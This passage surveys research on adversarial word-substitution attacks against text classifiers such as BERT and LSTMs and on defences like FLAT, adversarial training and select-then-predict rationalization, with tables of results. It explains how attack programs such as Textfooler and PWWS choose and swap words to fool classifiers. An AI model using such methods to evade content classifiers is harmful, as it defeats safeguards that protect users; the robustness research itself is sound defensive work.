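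A simpler remedy is to give similar words the same mask, but this clearly didn't protect the classifier from attack in a pilot experiment by Chen and Ji. They grouped words by their distance in the counter-fitted space, gave each group one mask, and trained a CNN on AG News. With 10 to 50 groups, the CNN classified about 91% of the original news items correctly, but its accuracy after a Textfooler attack was only 1.2% to 1.9%. An ordinary CNN with no masks scored 8.7% after the same kind of attack. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the shared masks may not have made the CNN more vulnerable.

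The groups were probably too large for a good test. The AG News vocabulary has 21,821 words, so even with 50 groups, each mask covered more than 400 words on average, most of which can't have been synonyms. The masks also started at 1, and if they stayed near 1, the CNN was effectively unmasked.

Smaller groups might not have solved the problem either, because a classifier can respond differently to two words with the same mask. Suppose "splendid" has the embedding (0.3, 0.6) in the toy network. With a mask of 0.90 on each word, "a fantastic movie" gets a probability of 0.88, but "a splendid movie" gets only 0.62 because the classifier has never learned that "splendid" is praise.

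### When different scores are correct

Unequal scores are a fault only if the two words mean the same thing in context. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, checked this for several attack programs. They began with PWWS, the other program Chen and Ji used, which takes its replacements from WordNet. A WordNet entry lists synonyms for every sense of a word. In "I highly recommend it", "commend" fits the sense of "recommend" used here, but "urge" belongs to a different sense.

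Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 replacements that PWWS had made in AG News texts to fool a BERT classifier. Only 20.2% were synonyms for the original word in the sense used in the text, while 75.4% were synonyms for another sense of the word and 3.8% were other forms of the same word. For example, PWWS replaced "blood" with "lineage" in a news item about a scientist who had analysed a politician's blood.

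For Textfooler, they looked at the 30 nearest counter-fitted neighbours of each word that the program had replaced. These are the average numbers of each type:

| Type of candidate | Average number out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Synonym in the right sense | 0.22 |
| Synonym in another sense | 1.01 |
| Antonym | 0 |
| Other form of the same word | 1.55 |
| None of these | 27.22 |

Counter-fitting had removed the antonyms, as intended, but few of the remaining words were synonyms. Textfooler filters its candidates, so the table doesn't give the error rate of its final replacements, but the filters are weak. In one news item, Textfooler changed "manned rocket" to "desolate bomb". In Chiang and Lee's test, word similarity scored 0.627 at separating synonyms in the right sense from synonyms in the wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Textfooler also checks the similarity of the surrounding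 text, but antonyms scored about as well on that check as real synonyms.

These rates may be too pessimistic. Chiang and Lee identified each word's sense automatically, which is error-prone, and WordNet divides senses so finely that readers might accept some replacements counted as having the wrong sense. WordNet also omits many acceptable replacements. In some earlier studies, but not others, people judged that most altered texts kept their meaning. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports that, for a newer attack, raters found the original meaning preserved in only 7% of the altered texts, changed in 63%, and replaced by nonsense in 30%. That attack also deletes words and takes its replacements from a language model, so its results don't carry over directly to Textfooler or PWWS.

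Many of the words in Chen and Ji's comparison of synonym scores may also not have been synonyms, since they took ten "synonyms" for each word from the counter-fitted embeddings. Chiang and Lee found that only about one in 25 of a word's 30 nearest neighbours was a synonym by WordNet's standard, though the share may be higher among the ten nearest. Some of the differences in scores were therefore probably correct, because the words differed in meaning.

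An example in Chen and Ji's paper has the same problem. Textfooler changed "jacquot's tosca is a treat" to "jacquot's tosca is a cure". Here "treat" means something enjoyable, but "cure" is close only to the medical sense of "treat". Counter-fitted embeddings have one vector per spelling, which has to cover both senses, and Textfooler allows nouns and verbs to replace each other. After the change, an ordinary LSTM's prediction switched from positive to negative. An adversarially trained LSTM still predicted positive, but its most important word moved from "treat" to "is". Neither response makes much sense, but "cure" should count for less than "treat", because calling a film a cure isn't ordinary praise.

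"Bad" and "wicked" are close in meaning, but critics also use "wicked" as a compliment, as in "a wicked sense of humour". The CNN may have learned to treat "wicked" as positive from reviews like that. It was still wrong about "a very wicked sign", where the word is negative in context.

In VMASK, a word and its synonym can rightly receive different scores even if they are interchangeable in a particular sentence, because each word's score is global and applies to every text. For example, "commend" can replace "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", but reviewers may use "commend" mostly in sentences like "I commend the cast for trying". "Commend" would then be a weaker sign of a positive review and should have a lower score.

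Training a classifier to ignore substitutions can also make it ignore changes that matter. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, trained BERT on natural language inference while randomly replacing words with near neighbours from GloVe. They then tested it with two attacks. A synonym attack succeeds if the prediction changes when it shouldn't, and an antonym attack succeeds if the prediction stays the same when it should change. They also tried a training method that pulls a text towards its synonym version inside the network and pushes it away from its antonym version:

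| Training | Successful synonym attacks | Successful antonym attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| Random synonym replacement | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| Synonyms pulled together, antonyms pushed apart | 25.7% | 34.3% |

Random replacement made BERT much more stable under synonym substitution but somewhat worse at detecting antonyms. Part of that decline may come from using GloVe neighbours as synonyms, since these neighbours can include antonyms. Making only the mask scores similar is less risky, because two antonyms can be equally important as long as the classifier still distinguishes their meanings.

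## FLAT: training the masks to treat substituted words alike

In 2022, Chen and Ji proposed FLAT (feature-level adversarial training), which aims to make a classifier give the same prediction for a text and its reworded version, and for the same reasons. It adds VMASK's mask layer to the classifier, trains on both original and reworded texts, and penalizes differences between the mask scores of a word and its substitute.

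### Attacking the classifier and retraining it

FLAT needs altered texts that fool the classifier. Chen and Ji generated these with Textfooler and PWWS, two programs that replace one word after another until the prediction changes or they run out of options. Textfooler first deletes each word in turn to measure how much the classifier depends on it, then replaces the most important words first. It takes replacements from the word's neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings. Each replacement has to be the right part of speech, and a separate sentence-comparison model has to rate the new text as close to the old one. PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet and swaps the names of people and places for similar names. It chooses which words to replace by combining each word's importance with how much its best replacement weakens the prediction.

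Both programs therefore concentrate on words the classifier relies on and replacements it handles differently from the originals. These pairs are also the most likely to have very different mask scores.

Ordinary adversarial training adds each altered text x′ to the training data with the label y of the original text x:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathcal L(f(x),y)\bigr]+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathcal L(f(x'),y)\bigr].$$

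Here f is the classifier with weights θ, and the loss L is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class. The formula rewards correct predictions regardless of how the classifier reaches them, so a classifier can minimize it while relying on "clever" in one version of a review and "cinema" in the other.

One round of attacking and retraining is rarely enough, because the retrained classifier has weaknesses of its own. Chen and Ji first trained an ordinary classifier on the original texts. They attacked it, collected the altered texts that fooled it, and trained on the originals and altered texts together. They then attacked the newest version to get fresh examples, and repeated the process three to five times, until the results settled. They attacked every training text for SST-2 and TREC, but only a random 10,000 for IMDB and AG News to save computing time. Ordinary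 adversarial training got the same number of rounds as FLAT, so the comparison is fair in that respect.

In *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained BERT on SST-2 with one to four altered versions of each text. More versions made the classifier harder to fool, but the improvement had mostly levelled off by the third or fourth.

### One pair of words in the loss

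FLAT replaces the classifier's input with the masked text and adds two terms to the loss:

$$\min_{\theta,\varphi}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathcal L(f(W\odot x),y)-\beta H(W)\bigr]+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathcal L(f(W'\odot x'),y)-\beta H(W')\bigr]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{i:\,x_i\neq x'_i}\bigl|\varphi(x_i)-\varphi(x'_i)\bigr|\Bigr].$$

W and W′ are the random masks for the original and the altered text, and φ(x) is the global importance score of the word x. The entropy term H, weighted by β, comes from VMASK and pulls the scores of unhelpful words towards 0.5. FLAT adds the last term, which sums the gaps between the scores of the old and new words at the positions where the two texts differ, and multiplies the total by γ.

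The toy pair from the previous section shows how large these terms are. "Fantastic" had a score of 0.90 and "marvelous" a score of 0.40, and the toy network gave "a fantastic movie" a probability of 0.88 and "a marvelous movie" 0.73. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.001, the values that Chen and Ji chose for their LSTM on SST-2, the loss changes as follows when the score of "marvelous" rises to 0.90:

| Part of the loss | Scores 0.90 and 0.40 | Both scores 0.90 |
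|---|---|---|
| Prediction, "a fantastic movie" | 0.1269 | 0.1269 |
| Prediction, "a marvelous movie" | 0.3133 | 0.1269 |
| Entropy of the two words | −0.0998 | −0.0650 |
| Penalty on the gap | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Total | 0.3409 | 0.1888 |

The better prediction for "a marvelous movie" lowers the loss by 0.186, and the entropy term raises it by 0.035. Closing a gap of 0.5 between the scores lowers the loss by only 0.0005. In this example, then, nearly all of the reduction comes from predicting the correct label for the altered text rather than from the penalty on the score gap.

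The formula for the best score from the VMASK section suggests the same. With the classifier held fixed, the penalty adds γ to the benefit Δ of the lower-scoring word and subtracts γ from that of the higher-scoring word. This moves each score by at most γ/(4β), or 0.0025. If a program summed the penalty over a batch of 64 texts but averaged the other terms, that limit would rise to 0.16, which could matter. Other settings could also make the penalty much stronger. With γ = 1 and β = 0.1, for example, it could close almost any gap between the two scores. The instructions for the released code, UVa-NLP's *FLAT*, recommend trying values from 0.0001 to 1,000 for both β and γ, and note that the best ones vary with the model and dataset.

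Even a strong penalty only makes two scores equal. The penalty is equally low whether both are 0.5 or both are 0.9, so the prediction loss has to determine their shared value.

Because the scores are global, training on a single altered review changes the score of "marvelous" in every text. Chen and Ji rely on this to protect the classifier against new altered texts that contain the same substitutes. They see this as an advantage over penalising the difference between two post-hoc explanations, because that penalty depends on the choice of explanation method.

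The drawback is that FLAT also changes the scores of bad substitutes, in every text where they appear. After FLAT, the LSTM classified both the "treat" and "cure" versions of the review from the previous section as positive, for corresponding reasons. Chen and Ji present this as a success, but a high score for "cure" could do harm in other reviews. Bad pairs like this one must be common in the training data, given what Chiang and Lee found about the replacements these programs choose.

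### A lead in every comparison

Chen and Ji tested FLAT with an LSTM, a CNN, BERT and DeBERTa, a later and more accurate relative of BERT. They used SST-2, IMDB, AG News and TREC and ran both attacks, which makes 32 settings. In each, they compared ordinary training, ordinary adversarial training and FLAT. The two adversarially trained versions learned from the same attack that later tested them. This selection of results gives the after-attack accuracy and the average Kendall's tau between the Integrated Gradients explanations of the original and altered texts:

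| Setting | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, adversarial | Accuracy, FLAT | Tau, ordinary | Tau, adversarial | Tau, FLAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, SST-2, Textfooler | 5.05% | 12.36% | 17.76% | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| CNN, SST-2, Textfooler | 1.98% | 2.53% | 37.07% | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| BERT, SST-2, Textfooler | 4.72% | 5.60% | 12.41% | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| DeBERTa, SST-2, Textfooler | 5.22% | 7.96% | 11.59% | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
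| BERT, SST-2, PWWS | 11.70% | 14.44% | 14.61% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| BERT, IMDB, Textfooler | 3.84% | 23.28% | 28.35% | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| CNN, AG News, PWWS | 18.86% | 33.21% | 71.37% | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| LSTM, TREC, Textfooler | 44.40% | 51.20% | 55.20% | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.68 |

FLAT had the highest after-attack accuracy and the highest tau in all 32 settings. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, it raised after-attack accuracy by 7.7 points on average, but two very large gains for the CNN inflate that average, and the median gain was 5.2 points. Tau rose by 0.09 on average. Accuracy on unaltered texts stayed within two points of the ordinary classifier's.

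These classifiers were still easy to fool. BERT with FLAT classified 91.54% of the original SST-2 reviews correctly but only 12.41% after Textfooler's attack, so the attack succeeded on 86% of the reviews that the classifier had originally got right.

Ordinary adversarial training helped the explanations much less. Tau was lower than with ordinary training in 12 of the 32 settings and the same in six, and most of the declines were in BERT and DeBERTa. This is the best evidence for Chen and Ji's argument that correct predictions on altered texts don't guarantee consistent reasons. But according to the documentation of TextAttack, the toolkit used to run the attacks, ordinary adversarial training improved interpretability for BERT and RoBERTa (another close relative of BERT) when the altered texts came from A2T, an attack that takes less computation. Interpretability is broader than agreement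 between the explanations of two wordings, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

FLAT also helped against attacks that weren't used in training. Chen and Ji took the SST-2 classifiers trained against Textfooler and attacked them with PWWS and five other programs. Gene and IGA combine and mutate altered texts over many generations. PSO takes its replacements from HowNet, a database that breaks word meanings into smaller units, and Clare and BAE use a language model to find words that fit the gap. FLAT had the highest after-attack accuracy in all 24 comparisons. For BERT, it beat ordinary adversarial training by 0.8 to 5.1 points.

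All six of these attacks work on individual words. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) argues that penalties added to a text classifier's training tend to work against only one type of attack. Its example is a penalty that draws synonyms' embeddings together, which does nothing against changes to letters or whole sentences. FLAT's penalty probably has the same limit, since it needs a one-to-one match between old and new words.

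### How much of the gain is noise?

Chen and Ji ran each setting only once, so their results don't show how much the numbers would vary if they repeated the training. Their test of FLAT's separate parts gives some idea. They trained the LSTM on SST-2 against Textfooler with and without the entropy term and the penalty:

| Terms in the loss | Accuracy on original texts | After-attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
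| Entropy and penalty | 84.79% | 17.76% |
| Entropy only | 83.96% | 9.99% |
| Penalty only | 84.34% | 8.18% |
| Neither | 84.40% | 8.35% |

The table appears to show that FLAT needs both terms. The penalty does nothing alone, which makes sense because without the entropy term all the masks stayed close to 1, so there were hardly any gaps between them to penalise.

The last row is more puzzling. Chen and Ji say that FLAT becomes ordinary adversarial training when every mask is 1 and there is no penalty. With neither term, the masks were nearly 1, so the result should have been close to that of ordinary adversarial training. But ordinary adversarial training scored 12.36% after the attack, four points higher, and 82.32% on the original texts, two points lower.

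With 1,821 test reviews, random sampling of the reviews gives the difference between two such after-attack accuracies a standard error of about one point. A four-point gap is too large for sampling to explain and more likely comes from training, through the random starting weights, the altered texts produced in each round, or the settings. For instance, UVa-NLP's example commands use a learning rate of 0.01 for ordinary adversarial training of an LSTM or CNN and 0.005 for FLAT.

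If two nearly equivalent ways of training can end up four points apart, FLAT's lead of 5.4 points for this LSTM is not much evidence by itself. Fourteen of FLAT's 32 leads over ordinary adversarial training are smaller than four points. The drop from 17.76% to 9.99% without the penalty is larger, but surprisingly large for a term that contributes 0.0005 to the loss. It also rests on one run of each version.

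The CNN results also look erratic. On SST-2, the CNN that FLAT trained against Textfooler scored 42.56% when attacked by PWWS, while the one trained against PWWS scored only 14.83%. Training against PWWS should have helped more, so the first CNN probably came from an unusually good run or had unusually good settings. The CNN trained against Textfooler also produced the jump from 1.98% to 37.07%, the most impressive result on SST-2.

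Noise can't easily explain why FLAT did better in all 32 comparisons, though. If the two methods were equally good, that result would be extraordinarily unlikely, even allowing for some overlap between the comparisons. A systematic advantage in tuning is harder to rule out. FLAT has two extra settings, β and γ, and their recommended range gives 64 combinations. Chen and Ji also chose their settings by accuracy on the standard test sets, which should have been kept for the final measurement. But the texts they used for this were unaltered, so the choice is more likely to have inflated accuracy on unaltered texts than accuracy after an attack. FLAT probably does help, but these experiments don't show by how much.

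### Which explanations became more stable?

Chen and Ji computed the tau values in the results with Integrated Gradients and repeated the measurement with LIME. Apart from comparing synonym scores in two LSTMs, they didn't measure whether a text's mask scores agree with those of its altered version.

The masks affect Integrated Gradients directly. The classifier multiplies each word's embedding by its score, so the score is a factor in the importance that Integrated Gradients assigns to the word. In the toy network, "fantastic" and "marvelous" would get equal importance if their scores were equal, and "marvelous" would get less than half as much if its score were 0.40. Part of the rise in tau may therefore come from the design of the mask rather than from a wider change in how the classifier works.

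A second difficulty is that tau is averaged over all test texts, including those whose prediction changed when words were replaced. For ordinary BERT on SST-2, Textfooler changed the prediction for about 95% of the reviews that BERT had classified correctly. An explanation ought to change when the prediction does, so a tau of 0.35 for that classifier isn't clear evidence of unstable explanations. FLAT reduces the number of changed predictions, which could raise the average tau even if the explanations of the other texts stayed as unstable as before. This can't fully explain FLAT's higher tau, because ordinary adversarial training also prevented many changed predictions for BERT on IMDB, yet tau fell from 0.38 to 0.34. Separate averages for changed and unchanged predictions would have shown whether FLAT also makes explanations more stable when the prediction stays the same.

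The classifiers were also tested on different texts, since each attack searches for weaknesses in the classifier it targets. A classifier that is harder to fool may require more word replacements, which would tend to lower its tau and make FLAT look worse than it is. A fair comparison of the explanations would need the same set of reworded texts for all the classifiers.

The top-five intersection also rose with FLAT. Chen and Ji count a word and its substitute as a match, which is reasonable for this purpose, but the measure has a further problem on short texts. TREC questions average ten words, so even two unrelated rankings would share about half of their top five. With LIME, ordinary BERT under Textfooler had a top-five intersection of 0.79 on TREC, which suggests stable explanations, but a tau of only 0.08, which suggests almost unrelated ones.

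### Why LIME explanations still disagree

FLAT also had the highest tau with LIME in all 32 settings, but in 14 of them its tau was only 0.01 or 0.02 higher than with ordinary training. The values for BERT were very low. On IMDB under Textfooler, tau was 0.13 with ordinary training, 0.10 with adversarial training and 0.14 with FLAT. Under PWWS, FLAT did better, with 0.24 against 0.13.

LIME's random sampling is one possible reason. An IMDB review has hundreds of words, most of which hardly affect the prediction, so their order in a LIME ranking is largely random. Running LIME twice on an unaltered review would show how much of the disagreement comes from sampling, but Chen and Ji don't report this test. Review length alone can't be the reason, because the CNN with FLAT reached a tau of 0.50 on the same dataset.

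Tang, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, tested whether unstable explanations come from the classifier or the explanation method, using LIME, SampleShapley and a related method, Kernel Shapley. In one condition they disturbed the classifier by adding random noise to the word embeddings. In the other they left the text and the classifier alone and added noise to the output probabilities that the explanation method receives. Noise in the embeddings steadily lowered tau, while noise in the output left it unchanged. They concluded that the classifier is probably the main source of the instability.

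The second condition may be too easy to pass. The published formula has one noise value for each class. If LIME receives the same noise for every damaged copy of a text, all the probabilities for a class shift by the same amount and shrink or grow by the same factor. The weights in LIME's linear formula then change by that factor too, so their ranking stays the same however fragile the method is. Using separate noise for each copy would be a harder test.

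The results for FLAT suggest that the explanation method matters too. For BERT on IMDB under Textfooler, tau was 0.46 with Integrated Gradients and 0.14 with LIME for the same classifier. The LIME figure comes from a random sample of 1,000 pairs, but sampling can't account for a difference that large.

### Later defences of the prediction

More recent methods protect predictions better than FLAT, as far as results from different experiments can be compared. Wang and colleagues tested nine earlier defences on the full SST-2 test set, using BERT and the same attack toolkit. FLAT wasn't among them, but their ordinary BERT scored 6.32% under Textfooler and 13.78% under PWWS, close to the 4.72% and 11.70% for Chen and Ji's ordinary BERT. The best of the nine reached 18.07% under Textfooler and 24.00% under PWWS, compared with FLAT's 12.41% and 14.61%.

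Their own method, PURE, reached 30.37% and 36.02% without using any altered texts. It removes the direction that a text's word vectors in BERT's last layer have most in common, on the theory that attacks exploit such dominant directions. PURE worked less well on Qwen2.5, a generative language model from 2024. With ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 was about as easy to fool as BERT, which dates from 2018, and its after-attack accuracy under Textfooler was 5.66%. PURE raised that only to 9.06%, or to 13.18% when they removed three directions.

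In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, Bouri and Saoud (2025) calculate an upper limit on how fast each output of a network layer can change with each of its inputs, and add the sum of these limits to the loss. This makes the classifier less sensitive to small changes in any embedding, whereas FLAT works on the word pairs that an attack has found. On 500 IMDB reviews, their BERT classifier scored 90.6% under Textfooler, compared with 10.3% for ordinary BERT. FLAT's 28.35% on IMDB comes from a different setup, so the size of the gap between the two methods is uncertain.

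Papers define after-attack accuracy differently. *S-GBT* (2026), which tests a related defence on CNNs and LSTMs, calculates it only over texts that the classifier got right before the attack. By that measure, BERT with FLAT would score 13.6% on SST-2 instead of 12.4%.

Other defences leave the classifier unchanged and work on the altered text. *RTD-Guard* (2026) tries to detect replaced words. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (Gupta, Blum and colleagues, 2023) trains a language model to rewrite a suspicious text before the classifier receives it. On SST-2, rewriting raised accuracy under attack by more than four points over the best existing defence. It also helped on AG News without further training. However, rewriting creates a problem for explanations, because the words the classifier relied on may not be in the user's text.

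### Penalising differences between explanations

FLAT's penalty is a form of consistency training, which *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) defines as any training that rewards a model for similar outputs or internal values on related inputs, without needing labels for them. In FLAT, the related inputs are the two wordings and the internal values are the mask scores. The penalty can be low even when the mask scores are wrong, as long as they are similar for both wordings, so FLAT also needs the correct labels.

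A consistency penalty does not always make a classifier more consistent. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) added one to a text classifier that sorts users' requests by intent, using copies of the requests with words swapped, deleted or repeated. Consistency fell from 89.4% to 89.0% on one dataset and from 66.5% to 58.8% on another. The paper suggests that the classifier's normal training already drew texts of the same class together, so the penalty could add little and the damaged copies introduced noise. The penalty applied to predictions, not to word importance, so these results are only indirect evidence about FLAT.

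Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard (2023), in *DARE*, penalise differences between explanations directly. Their method, FAR, which they adapted from work on images, searches during training for a rewording that changes both the prediction and the explanation as much as possible. It then trains the classifier on the loss

$$(1-\delta)\,\mathcal L(f(x'),y)+\delta\,d\bigl[A(x'),A(x)\bigr],$$

where A is the Integrated Gradients explanation, d is the distance between two explanations, and δ sets the balance between the two aims. FLAT compares one fixed score for each replaced word, while FAR compares the importance of every word in the text. It can therefore respond when a substitution changes the importance of a word elsewhere in the sentence.

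Ivankay and colleagues tested the trained classifiers on medical texts with an attack that had to leave the predicted label unchanged. This avoids the problem of changed predictions in Chen and Ji's measurements. The figures are the average cosine similarity between the Integrated Gradients explanations before and after the attack, where 1 means the same pattern of importance and 0 means no relation:

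| Texts | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts of cancer research | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Patients' drug reviews | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Hospital discharge summaries | 0.00 | 0.00 | not reported |

FAR did better than ordinary adversarial training on both datasets with reported FAR results, although the standard deviations are large, between 0.21 and 0.45. The result for the discharge summaries may be missing because FAR needs a lot of memory and the summaries average 2,500 words.

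The gains also carried over to explanation methods that FAR hadn't trained on. On the drug reviews, similarity rose from 0.25 to 0.77 for DeepLIFT, another method that compares a text with a baseline. This partly answers Chen and Ji's objection that a penalty on post-hoc explanations would depend on the explanation method.

Some of the rewordings in these tests changed the meaning. In one drug review, the attack changed "I didn't feel much better or happier" to "much better or anything", and the similarity of the explanations fell to −0.32. A language model chose the replacement because it fitted the context, and the automatic check rated the two texts as 0.99 similar. But replacing "happier" removed information about the drug's effect, so some change in the explanation was appropriate. Training a classifier to ignore such changes could make its explanations more stable but less accurate.

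*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (Li, He and colleagues, 2023) measured faithfulness instead of agreement between wordings. Its method, REGEX, makes a classifier less sensitive to small changes in the embeddings and trains the classifier's attention weights to match the Integrated Gradients importances. On SST, comprehensiveness for Integrated Gradients rose from 0.26 to 0.43 and sufficiency from 0.41 to 0.49 (higher is better for both). The scores being compared come from two different classifiers, a weakness shared by VMASK's AOPC results.

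## Select-then-predict models when text is inserted

A select-then-predict model discards most of the text before classifying it, whereas FLAT only weakens words, so its classifier can still use the whole text. As in L2X, a selector gives each word a mask of 0 or 1 and a predictor receives only the words with a mask of 1, but here the predictor is the classifier itself. The kept words, called the rationale, also serve as the explanation. In principle, this design should cope well with inserted text, because the selector can drop an irrelevant added sentence before it reaches the predictor.

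### Two networks that learn from one label

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, introduced the design and tested it on beer reviews. The reviewers had rated each beer separately for aspects such as appearance and smell. Both networks learn only from these ratings, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and nobody tells the selector which words matter. With f for the predictor, x for the embeddings, z for the selector's mask and y for the rating, training minimises the average of

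$$\bigl(f(z\odot x)-y\bigr)^2+\lambda_1\sum_t z_t+\lambda_2\sum_t|z_t-z_{t-1}| .$$

The first term rewards a correct prediction from the kept words. The second penalises each kept word, which makes the rationale sparse. The third penalises each start or stop in the selection, which favours phrases over scattered words. Lei and colleagues set λ₁ between 0.0002 and 0.0004 and λ₂ to twice that. With λ₁ = 0.0003, keeping all 145 words of an average review adds a penalty of 0.0435, the same as misjudging the rating by 0.21. Keeping two adjacent words, such as "deep amber", adds 0.0018, compared with 0.0030 if the same words were apart.

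The masks are hard choices, so no gradient passes through them, which was also a problem for L2X. Lei and colleagues draw several masks for each text and adjust the selector to make those with low loss more probable. Most later versions use the Gumbel-softmax relaxation instead. They also tend to replace the penalty on each selected word with a penalty for missing a target share, such as 10% of the text. For classification, they use the negative log probability of the correct class instead of squared error.

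Lei and colleagues tested the rationales by checking whether the kept words came from sentences that people had marked as describing the relevant aspect. For appearance, 96.3% did, compared with 80.6% for an attention-based model that selected a similar amount of text. Their model scored 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate.

These results depended on careful selection of the training reviews. The ratings for different aspects had an average correlation of 0.64, so praise for a beer's smell also predicted a good rating for its appearance. Lei and colleagues therefore predicted each aspect's rating from the other four and trained on the reviews where that prediction was furthest off. They left out taste because, even in the reviews selected for it, its rating correlated too closely with the overall rating.

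VIB and SPECTRA are later versions of the select-then-predict model that appear in the experiments with inserted text. VIB, by Paranjape and colleagues, uses a penalty to hold the probability of keeping each word or sentence near a preset rate. If the rate is 0.1, the penalty before weighting is zero for a keep probability of 0.1 and 1.76 for one of 0.9.

SPECTRA, which Guerreiro and Martins (2021), in *SPECTRA*, introduced, avoids random draws. Its selector gives each word a score s, and the mask is the solution of

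$$\max_{0\le z_i\le 1,\;\sum_i z_i\le B}\;\sum_i s_i z_i+r\sum_i z_i z_{i+1}-\tfrac12\sum_i z_i^2 .$$

B is a budget for the length of the rationale, and r rewards keeping neighbouring words together. Suppose r is zero, the budget is one word, and three words have scores of 1.4, 0.9 and 0.2. Their mask values are then 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The same text always gets the same mask, and many words get a value of exactly zero. Guerreiro and Martins found that results varied less between training runs with these masks than with random ones.

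Researchers still use the basic design. *MIL-BERT* (2026), for example, applies it to long documents. Part of the design's appeal is the guarantee, described by Liu, Niu and colleagues in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025), that words outside the rationale contribute nothing to the prediction. But this is true only of the predictor. The selector still reads the whole text, so a dropped word can change the prediction by changing which other words the selector keeps.

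### How training can settle on the wrong words

The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the kept words are the real evidence. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) describes a failure called degeneration, in which the rationale encodes the class through trivial features such as punctuation or position. In the paper's toy example, the selector keeps the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. The predictor can then be right every time, even though the kept words don't explain why a text is negative or positive. This is the same label leakage that affects L2X.

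As a remedy, Yu and colleagues add a third network that predicts the class from the dropped words. Training penalizes the selector unless the dropped words are much less informative than the kept ones. In the toy example, the dropped words still contain nearly all the evidence, so the third network predicts accurately and the selector is penalized. However, this remedy conflicts with keeping rationales short, because a long review often repeats its verdict in several places.

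A rationale can also consist of meaningful words that predict the label without being the reason for it, such as words about smell when the label is about appearance. Lei and colleagues tried to remove such spurious correlations from their data. Liu and colleagues argue that the selector can create them even when the data contain none.

A small example shows how. Suppose that half of all reviews are positive and every review contains a full stop, so the full stop says nothing about the class. An untrained selector happens to keep it in 30% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones. Among the reviews in which the predictor receives a full stop, 75% are now positive:

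$$P(\text{positive}\mid\text{full stop in text})=0.5,\qquad P(\text{positive}\mid\text{full stop kept})=0.75 .$$

The predictor learns to treat the full stop as a sign of praise, which rewards the selector for keeping it in more of the positive reviews. Liu and colleagues show a real case, which they admit is cherry-picked, where the whole rationale for a positive beer review was one full stop. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) uses the term interlocking for this kind of feedback, in which the predictor adapts to poor rationales and its success then leads the selector to produce more of them.

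In one experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a selector to keep about 10% of each beer review, without rewarding it for choosing useful words. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A classifier trained on full reviews classified only about 58% of the same fragments correctly, so they contained little real evidence. But the first predictor did much worse on new reviews. It may have memorised the training fragments, which it could do even if the selector created no correlation. Memorising would still harm the training, because the selector isn't pushed to find better words when the predictor already succeeds with random ones.

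In another, more direct test of the idea, they trained an extra selector, the attacker, to pick words from each review that make the predictor choose the wrong class. If the predictor treats a full stop as praise, the attacker can pick the full stop from a negative review. The attack succeeded very often against ordinary models. This result isn't conclusive either, since a negative review can contain some real praise for the attacker to pick.

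Their remedy trains the predictor to give both classes a probability of 0.5 whenever it receives the attacker's words. The predictor should still treat real praise as positive, even if the attacker uses the same words, provided praise is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. It then gets a target of 1 for praise at least as often as a target of 0.5, so its output should settle at 0.75 or more. With the remedy, the attack's success rate fell to around 50%. The rationales also matched human markings better in all nine beer-review comparisons with Lei and colleagues' design. The largest gain was for appearance with 10% of the text kept, where F1 rose from 48.8 to 57.8. Each text result comes from one random seed, but the gains are consistent.

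Stronger networks don't always choose better rationales. In *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025) report that Lei and colleagues' design had an F1 score of 41.8 on the smell of beers with GRUs, which read word by word like an LSTM, but only 32.0 with BERT. They attribute this to BERT mixing so much context into each word that its last-layer vectors become very similar, which makes it harder for the selector to tell useful words from useless ones.

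Yuan and colleagues also counted how often BERT predicted correctly from a nearly meaningless rationale. They call this "failure" and use "degeneration" for rationales built on spurious correlations, so their terms differ from those of Yu and colleagues. Failure occurred in 47.7% of test reviews when a rationale counted as nearly meaningless if it missed at least 80% of the human-marked words and consisted of at least 30% punctuation, prepositions, articles and similar words. The 30% threshold is low, since a sensible phrase like "a nice finish of honey" meets it. With a threshold of 50%, the figure falls to 12.4%.

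Their method uses BERT's first seven layers, where the word vectors are still distinct, as the selector and the remaining five as the predictor. It also removes words in stages and trains the predictor on the full text as well as the rationale. On the smell reviews, its F1 score was 64.0, compared with 49.1 for the best earlier BERT-based method, so the problem is at least partly fixable. But this score measures plausibility, meaning agreement with human markings, and doesn't show how the model behaves when someone changes the text.

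### Inserted sentences and the prediction

Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, tested whether selectors drop inserted sentences. They compared VIB and SPECTRA with an ordinary BERT that uses the full text. The five tasks were checking claims against a passage (FEVER), judging answers to reading-comprehension questions (MultiRC), finding answers in a passage (SQuAD), classifying beer reviews, and classifying hotel reviews. The selectors chose whole sentences in the first three tasks and single words in the reviews.

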